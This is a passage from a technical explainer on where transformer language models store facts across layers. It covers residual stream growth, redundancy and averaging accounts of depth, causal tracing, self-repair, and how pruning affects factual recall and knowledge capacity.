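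However, greater use of the late layers seems to have helped reasoning more than factual recall. The better of the two growing methods raised the score on mathematical word problems from 13.75 to 18.59, but raised the score on questions answered from memory only from 18.61 to 19.08. With the other method, the memory score fell slightly, to 18.50.

Results from much deeper models also suggest that damping the growth of the stream isn't enough to make late layers useful at every depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that ordinary pre-norm models stop improving after 256 layers and get worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling get worse beyond 96. An exhaustive search for the best learning rate at each depth didn't remove the problem. Growth of the stream probably still explains part of the weakness of late layers.

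### Stretching the same computation over more layers

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematical word problems. They first compared the length of the vector that each layer adds with the length of the stream it receives:

$$\frac{\|a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\|}{\|x^{(l)}\|}$$

This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Growth of the stream alone would produce a gradual decline, like the fall from 0.17 at layer 35 to 0.15 at layer 45 in the worked example. Something else apparently changes around the middle.

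The vectors that layers added also changed direction around the middle of the network. Through most of the first half, they pointed partly against the residual stream, as if removing information from it. From the middle onwards, they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time. If layer $l$ normally adds the vector $\Delta^{(l)}$ and adds $\bar{\Delta}^{(l)}$ when an earlier layer is missing, its dependence on that earlier layer is

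$$\frac{\|\Delta^{(l)} - \bar{\Delta}^{(l)}\|}{\|\Delta^{(l)}\|}$$

A value of zero means that layer $l$ adds the same vector either way. The team used the largest value across tokens and prompts, so that rare but important uses of a layer would still count.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, and skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect. Yet skipping a second-half layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping a first-half one. Late layers therefore contribute to the prediction of the current token, even though the layers above them barely use their output.

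However, when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones, the second half of the layers hardly mattered, apart from a few at the very top. In the Space Needle prompt, this would mean that late layers at "Needle" help to predict the next word, "is", but do little to predict "Seattle" after "downtown". The same layers could still help at "downtown". This fits the division between recall at the subject and readout at the last token, although the team measured the effect on mathematical problems.

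Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation by comparing the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's residual stream. If the larger model repeated the smaller one's computation in its first 28 layers and then performed new computation, each of those 28 layers should match the smaller model's layer with the same number, and the last 20 should have no good match.

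Layers of the smaller and larger models matched best at roughly equal relative depth, so layer 9 of the smaller model would correspond to about layer 16 of the larger one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A good linear map shows that two streams contain similar information, but the models may have computed it differently. Both models also start from token embeddings and end with a next-token prediction, so if each moved gradually between the two, their layers could match at equal relative depth even if the steps in between differed. The researchers also acknowledge that the result comes from a single pair of models.

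Not all models show the same division into halves, either. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones. They seemed to add information independently of one another until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information across tokens.

Small changes at each layer can still add up to something useful. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Write Back the Δ* that residual states at neighbouring layers of Gemma 3 1B were very similar, but that the differences accumulated with depth. When they fed the change between layers 4 and 11 back into the model at layer 4, perplexity fell from 30.8 to 29.2. Feeding back layer 4's own state instead raised it to 31.1.

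### Averaging noisy estimates

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers make similar estimates of the same overall change to the stream. Each estimate has its own error, and adding layers helps because the errors partly cancel.

Suppose a model has $L$ such layers and each contributes $1/L$ of its estimate. Let $e_l$ be the error in layer $l$'s estimate, with a mean of zero and an average squared length of $s^2$. If the errors are independent, the average squared error of the final stream is

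$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} e_l\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{L^2}\cdot L s^2 = \frac{s^2}{L}$$

The loss is lowest when this error is zero. Near a minimum, a smooth function rises with the square of the distance from it, so the extra loss is also proportional to $1/L$. Going from 12 to 48 layers would cut this part of the loss to a quarter. If all the layers made the same error, the errors wouldn't cancel and the extra layers wouldn't help.

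Smooth step-by-step refinement would lead to a different rule. Here the model follows a gradually curving path, and each layer covers $1/L$ of it in a straight line. The path's direction changes by an amount proportional to $1/L$ within each step, so the error per step is proportional to $1/L^2$. If the errors of the $L$ steps are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of steps:

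$$\sqrt{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L^2} = \frac{1}{L^{3/2}}$$

Squaring this gives an extra loss proportional to $1/L^3$. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to $1/L$ and the extra loss is proportional to $1/L^2$. Doubling the depth would therefore cut this part of the loss to an eighth in the first case and a quarter in the second, compared with a half under averaging.

To see which rule language models follow, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width $m$, depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

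$$\mathrm{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathrm{loss}_0$$

The fit used 203 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study that trained models of many sizes, after leaving out the 40 points with the highest losses. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the layer count excluded the first and last layers, which behave differently. Both results are close to the value of 1 that averaging predicts and well below 3.

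The fit is less secure than it looks because the researchers chose the formula rather than deriving it. Depth and width also tend to increase together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are hard to separate. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. It is unclear why this spread is so much narrower than the ± 0.3 in the main result.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by large angles at every model depth, while the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Growth of the stream alone would produce a slower decline. In the worked example, the average middle-layer angle falls from 23 degrees with 12 layers to 14 degrees with 48, while an inverse relationship would reduce it to about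 6. The gap suggests that deeper models learn to make smaller changes, though training and differences in width could also affect the angles.

Almost all tokens, 99.6 percent in Pythia-410M, changed at a similarly even rate through the middle layers. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. If simple inputs needed only a few layers and complex ones needed many, some tokens should have stopped changing early.

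Successive changes to the stream also pointed in very different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. To check this reading, the team trained small "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate "teacher" networks with 128. Both consisted only of MLP layers with a residual stream.

- When every teacher layer had its own random weights, there was no smooth path to follow. The students' depth exponent was close to 1.
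- When all teacher layers shared the same weights, the path was smooth. The exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 as training converged.

An exponent near 1 could therefore indicate either averaging or smooth refinement in a model that hasn't finished training. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because the changes inside the first group of students resembled those in language models. But successive changes were also far from aligned in the second group, so their direction doesn't clearly distinguish the two explanations. The researchers say they can't rule out other mechanisms.

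### Which accounts fit together?

Normalisation is compatible with both other accounts. It explains why a late layer changes the direction of the residual stream less, but not what the layer computes.

Stretching and averaging could both occur if a model works in stages, each handled by a group of layers. A deeper model would have more layers in each group, so the stages would keep their relative depth, and the layers within a group would average out one another's errors. Liu and colleagues suggest this arrangement and illustrate it with a causal trace of the Space Needle prompt in Pythia-12B.

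The two accounts conflict if stretching means that every layer takes a distinct step that the next layer builds on. The skipping experiments suggest that this may be true of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, where later layers depend strongly on earlier ones. Averaging fits the second half better, because the layers there contribute to the output largely independently, so a single account may not describe a whole model.

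Under averaging, each layer in a group would hold a complete but noisy version of the fact and contribute only a fraction of the signal. The fact would therefore be neither strictly duplicated nor strictly divided. Removing one layer would do little harm, but one layer alone would usually be too weak to produce the answer.

### How much of this concerns MLP layers?

None of the three accounts gives a strong reason to expect MLP layers in particular to become redundant. The growth of the residual stream weakens attention and MLP outputs alike. In Llama 3.1 70B, the drop in the middle was sharpest for attention, which fits the pruning results showing that upper attention sublayers are easier to remove than MLP layers. The linear maps compare whole residual streams, so they can't separate the effects of attention from those of MLP layers.

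Sun and colleagues provide one small test of the difference. In their 130-million-parameter model, applying the scaling only after the MLP lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.43, while applying it only after attention raised perplexity to 26.89. This might mean that MLP outputs cause more harmful growth than attention outputs do, but the differences are small, and scaling the normalised inputs of both sublayers worked much better (25.76).

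The student networks are the most direct evidence about MLP layers because they contain no attention. They show that a stack of MLP layers can learn to average. But their inputs were random vectors and they had no facts to recall, so they don't show that MLP layers in a language model hold repeated copies of facts. The Pythia measurements come from language models, but they combine the changes made by attention and MLP sublayers.

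## Does redundancy explain why the location changes?

Redundancy probably doesn't explain the change on its own. Larger models can often lose a greater share of their layers and still work, but there is little evidence that the spare layers hold copies of facts. A fact spread thinly over many layers would produce many of the same measurements as copies would.

Spelled out, the explanation has four steps:

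1. A deep model has more MLP layers than it needs to recall a fact.
2. The surplus layers hold copies of facts that other layers also hold.
3. Because there are several copies, no single layer is decisive.
4. The measured location therefore blurs, or its peak moves to another depth.

The pruning results weakly support the first step and don't establish the second. A layer may be easy to remove because another layer holds the same fact, or because the removed layer held little or none of it.

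### One fact, split and then copied

The raw score that a model gives a token before the softmax is called a logit. Suppose a stored fact adds 6 to the logit of "Seattle", nothing else affects that logit, and the only rival, "Portland", has a logit of 4. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If $z$ is the logit of "Seattle", its probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z-4)}}$$

With $z = 6$, this gives 0.88.

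If two MLP layers each add 3, ablating one lowers the total from 6 to 3 and the probability to 0.27. If eight layers each add 0.75, ablating one lowers the total only to 5.25 and the probability to 0.78. Each layer of the deeper model seems to matter much less, but none is redundant, because all eight contributions are needed to reach 6. Ablating four of the eight lowers the total by 3, the same as ablating one of the two.

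Suppose instead that each of the eight layers holds the complete fact. If they all added 6 at once, the logit would be 48, so assume that only one layer adds 6 at a time, and that another does so if that layer is ablated. Ablating up to seven layers then leaves the logit unchanged, while ablating all eight lowers it by 6.

The next table gives the probability of "Seattle" in each case. Each restoration starts from a corrupted run in which no layer adds anything, so the probability starts at 0.02.

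| Arrangement | One layer ablated | Half the layers ablated | One layer restored | Half the layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided between two layers | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Divided among eight layers | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Copied in eight layers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Restoring one of eight parts raises the probability of "Seattle" by about 2 percentage points. Eight such gains add up to 15 points, but restoring all eight parts together raises it by 86, because the probability barely changes while "Seattle" is far behind the competing answer. Small effects from single layers therefore don't show that the layers contribute little together.

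### What each arrangement predicts

The example generalises as follows. The first row covers layers that are dispensable because they have no part in the fact.

| Arrangement | Ablate one layer | Ablate several | Restore one MLP output | Restore several MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensable layers with no part in the fact | No loss | No loss | No gain | No gain |
| Duplicated fact | Little or no loss | Little loss until the last copy goes, then nearly all of it | Large gain | Hardly more than from one |
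| Fact divided among many layers | Small loss | Loss grows with each layer | Small gain | Gain grows, often faster than the number of layers |

Ablating one layer hardly distinguishes these cases, although most discussions of redundancy rely on that test. Ablating several layers together, or restoring a single MLP output, distinguishes them much better. Under the averaging account, each layer adds a fraction of a noisy estimate of the whole answer, so the results should look mostly like those for a divided fact.

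The table assumes that the layers work in parallel. If each layer needs the output of the one before, ablating any one of them could lose the whole answer, however many layers share the work. In their case for pruning, Gromov and colleagues argue that if the residual stream were a sum of many independent terms, a model could lose a few of them with little change. Because the terms aren't independent, they expect pruning to work only where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer. Neither independent terms nor a slowly changing stream requires two layers to hold the same fact.

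In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, while restoring ten consecutive ones had a much larger effect. This fits better with a fact being divided across layers than with it being duplicated in them.

However, corrupted outputs from the other layers could have outweighed a correct copy. Suppose they raise the logit of "Portland" from 4 to 9. Restoring one copy would still raise the logit of "Seattle" to 6, but its probability would be only 0.05. Restoring ten layers also removes ten sources of corruption, so it could work even if each layer held a copy. One could test this by restoring one MLP output while setting the others to their average over many prompts, which would remove most of the misleading signal. A large gain from the single output would then be evidence for duplication.

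### A causal trace in Pythia-12B

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the averaging account, offer a causal trace as evidence of redundant storage. They wanted to know whether the groups of layers that can restore an answer grow in proportion to a model's depth. They chose six Pythia models, with 6 to 36 layers, to keep the comparison within one architecture.

Only the largest model, Pythia-12B, gave a usable result. The other five assigned "Seattle" a negligible probability even without corruption, so there was nothing to restore. The evidence therefore comes from one model, one sentence about the Space Needle, and one draw of noise, which the researchers kept fixed so that every restoration would start from the same baseline.

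In each test, Liu and colleagues restored the residual stream at one token, after one layer. In an earlier group of layers, restoring any of the three subject tokens substantially recovered the answer. In a later group, restoring "downtown" did. Within each group, the recovered probability fluctuated from layer to layer. They argue that if one layer were irreplaceable, restoring the stream at any point after it would give the same result. They take the fluctuation as a sign that several layers store similar information noisily, so that recovering any one of them is roughly sufficient.

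A restored stream contains everything the model has computed at that token so far. Suppose MLP layer 8 alone stores the fact, and attention doesn't read it from the subject until layer 20. Restoring the subject's stream after any layer from 8 to 19 would then bring back the answer. Twelve layers would each seem sufficient, although only one stores the fact.

The fluctuation is also weak evidence. Restoring a clean vector at one token leaves corrupted vectors at the others, and how much this mixture disrupts the model may differ by layer. With only one noise draw, we can't tell whether the fluctuation would recur. Restoring MLP outputs instead of the whole residual stream would be a better test.

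To compare depths, Liu and colleagues set their plot beside published plots for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and judge that the groups grow roughly in proportion to depth. This is consistent with both stretching and averaging. The comparison also brings back the differences between model families that the choice of six Pythia models was meant to avoid.

### Do later layers step in?

If some copies of a fact contributed only when needed, the model would show self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one sublayer's output at the last token with its output for a different prompt.

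They then compared the direct and total effects of each sublayer. The direct effect is what the sublayer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the sublayer's output is removed and all later sublayers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers build on earlier ones.

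The difference comes from changes in what later sublayers add. If $\mathrm{DE}(j)$ is the direct effect of sublayer $j$, the compensation after ablating sublayer $m$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(m) = \sum_{j > m} \left(\mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{ablated}}(j) - \mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{clean}}(j)\right)$$

Later sublayers compensated for about 70 percent of the effect of losing an attention sublayer in the middle of the model. If such a sublayer normally adds 2 to the logit, later ones would replace about 1.4 of it and the final logit would fall by only 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so nothing in the training procedure explicitly forced it to keep backup components.

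But not all of this compensation comes from a second copy of the fact. In some cases, a later attention sublayer added more than usual, as a backup would. In others, late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. They can do this without storing the fact. This second effect accounted for almost all the compensation after ablations about 70 percent of the way through the model.

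Some self-repair happens without any response from later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines the removal of single attention heads, including one in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model, attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation can compensate for a head in the last layer. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. If the stream became 10 percent shorter, the 5.25 left after ablating one of the eight layers in the earlier example would count as 5.83. On the tokens that a head affects most, this rescaling can make up for around 30 percent of the head's direct effect on average, although self-repair varies a lot from token to token.

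These results show that a small ablation effect doesn't mean a component is unimportant, as McGrath and colleagues warn. They are much weaker evidence that facts are duplicated across MLP layers, because the compensation was clearest for attention and the ablations were at the last token, where readout happens. A test for copies that matter for recall would have to ablate MLP layers at the subject's tokens and check whether later MLP layers at those tokens supply the missing information.

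### What happens to facts when layers go?

Duplicated facts should survive the removal of several layers. Multiple-choice tests can't establish this, because a model may still pick the right option after the fact has been weakened. Suppose pruning removes four of the eight layers in the earlier example, leaving "Seattle" with a logit of 3. If the model has to produce the city itself, it answers "Portland", which has a logit of 4. If the other options on a multiple-choice test have logits of 1, it still picks "Seattle". It would do so even with six layers removed, when "Seattle" has a logit of 1.5, but not with seven removed.

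Accuracy would therefore stay flat while the fact was gradually lost, then fall sharply. Gromov and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU, while the healed models' error on ordinary text rose steadily. They infer that the knowledge needed for MMLU survives until a critical number of layers is removed, and suggest that the shallow layers play the main part in storing it. But accuracy would follow the same curve if facts were divided among many layers, including the removed ones.

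The second question-answering test, BoolQ, doesn't resolve this either, because its yes-or-no questions are about a passage from which the model can infer the answer without recalling a stored fact. In a third test, Llama 2 70B reasoned step by step before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat as layers were removed, so pruned models don't seem to fail because they have to write many tokens. But the answers were still multiple-choice, and the intact model scored only about 43 percent this way, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly.

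Newer work shows that the measured effect of removing layers depends heavily on the form of the test. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers the intact models had written. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 percent of its performance on tests that score a fixed set of options, but 63.4 percent on tests that require it to write mathematics, code or summaries.

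They also removed single layers and gave the model 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only whether it ranked the first token of the right answer highest. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed certain layers near the middle of Llama, so the other layers didn't fully make up for them in arithmetic. The same test would work well for facts, because a model would have to name the city without options to choose from, and an error couldn't come from a breakdown later in a long answer.

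*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tests facts without answer options, using closed-book questions, which come with no passage containing the answer. But the researchers removed individual weights, not layers. They could remove 30 percent of the weights for the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA and 40 percent for those in WebQA, with a relative drop in accuracy of no more than 5 percent, averaged over four models. They could remove many more weights when they supplied a passage.

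Pruning therefore seems to harm recall from memory earlier than the ability to use a text. This is a reason to distrust claims that facts survive pruning when the evidence comes from reading tests. A model's tolerance for losing 30 percent of its weights doesn't show that it stores copies of facts, since many of those weights may have contributed little. It also doesn't show which layers store the facts.

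Some layers also matter more than others for truthful answers. *PruneCD* (2025) describes a search that removes one layer at a time from Llama models and selects those whose removal most lowers multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA. Removing the selected layers together substantially reduced truthfulness. This counts against the idea that all layers are interchangeable, but TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions as well as knowledge, and the search chose the layers because removing them does the most damage.

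### Is there room for copies?

If deeper models used their extra layers mainly for copies, they should store fewer different facts per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with models that they trained from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. Because the researchers had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information a model must hold to reproduce them:

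$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ the number of possible attribute combinations. The model's losses on names and attributes are $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the result is lower if the model is uncertain. Apart from the name, each biography contains 47.6 bits.

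When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with a modified GPT-2 design stored up to about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 3.8 million biographies. The peak was similar for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters and across different widths and depths, though single-layer models did slightly worse. A deeper model therefore does not have to use its added layers to store copies of the same facts.

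The researchers could also round the weights to 8 bits each with almost no loss of capacity, which limits how many copies of each fact the model can hold. One copy of all the facts takes 2 bits per parameter, so four separate copies would fill all 8 bits and eight would need 16.

Models with all their MLP layers removed still stored about 2 bits per parameter. Attention can therefore store facts too, which weakens the assumption that recall depends on how many MLP layers a model has. But the MLP layers aren't redundant. In a GPT-2 layer, the MLP has about twice as many parameters as the attention sublayer, so if storage per parameter stays constant, removing the MLP removes about two thirds of the layer's capacity. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the full model stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLP layers cut this by a factor of more than 1.5, so they seem to help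 a model learn rarer facts.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies that also found storage growing with model size at close to the best possible rate. All this is good evidence against extensive duplication in models that are already storing as many facts as they can. It is weaker evidence about large pretrained models, which may have unused capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. They also found that useless text in the training data can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. A large model may therefore use far less than 2 bits per parameter for facts. That would leave room for copies, but it would not show that the model makes them.

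Spare parameters could also make facts more robust without copying them. Garcia and colleagues calculated the margin by which the right answer beats its closest competitor in an MLP that they constructed by formula. For evenly spread keys and values, the smallest margin satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \geq 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of key-value pairs, $d$ the width of the stream and $C$ a constant. The square-root term measures interference between facts. Suppose it is 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.6. Halving the number of pairs raises the interference to 0.57 and lowers the guaranteed margin to 0.43, but the MLP still gets every fact right. Half of its pairs would look dispensable on a test of accuracy, although it never held a second copy of anything. The formula covers a single MLP, but a stack of layers with spare capacity could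 behave similarly.

### Would spare layers move the peak?

If the extra copies of a fact were spread evenly around the original layer, the measured location would cover more layers, but its centre would not move. The peak would move only if most of the extra copies were on one side.

The pruning results suggest how this could happen, since the most dispensable layers tend to be the middle and later ones. If deeper models kept recall in the same early layers and added spare layers above them, the layer number would stay constant and the relative depth would fall, even without extra copies of the fact.

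The 13-model comparison gives the redundancy explanation mixed support. Most MLP peaks fell in the same few early layers whatever the model's depth, but the window may have caused that. The residual stream peaks tended to move up in deeper models, which fits the idea that the same processing stretches over more layers better than the idea that deeper models have spare layers on top. Some of the contrast between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL may come from comparing readout with recall, and redundancy isn't needed to explain that part.

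Self-repair could shift the results of ablation studies in the other direction. Ablation understates the importance of a layer when later layers can compensate for its loss, but the last few layers have few or no layers after them to do this. An ablation study may therefore place facts in later layers than the ones that store them. If deeper models compensate more, facts would appear to move to later layers in larger models even if their actual location didn't change. McGrath and colleagues studied only one model, so they can't show whether compensation changes with size.
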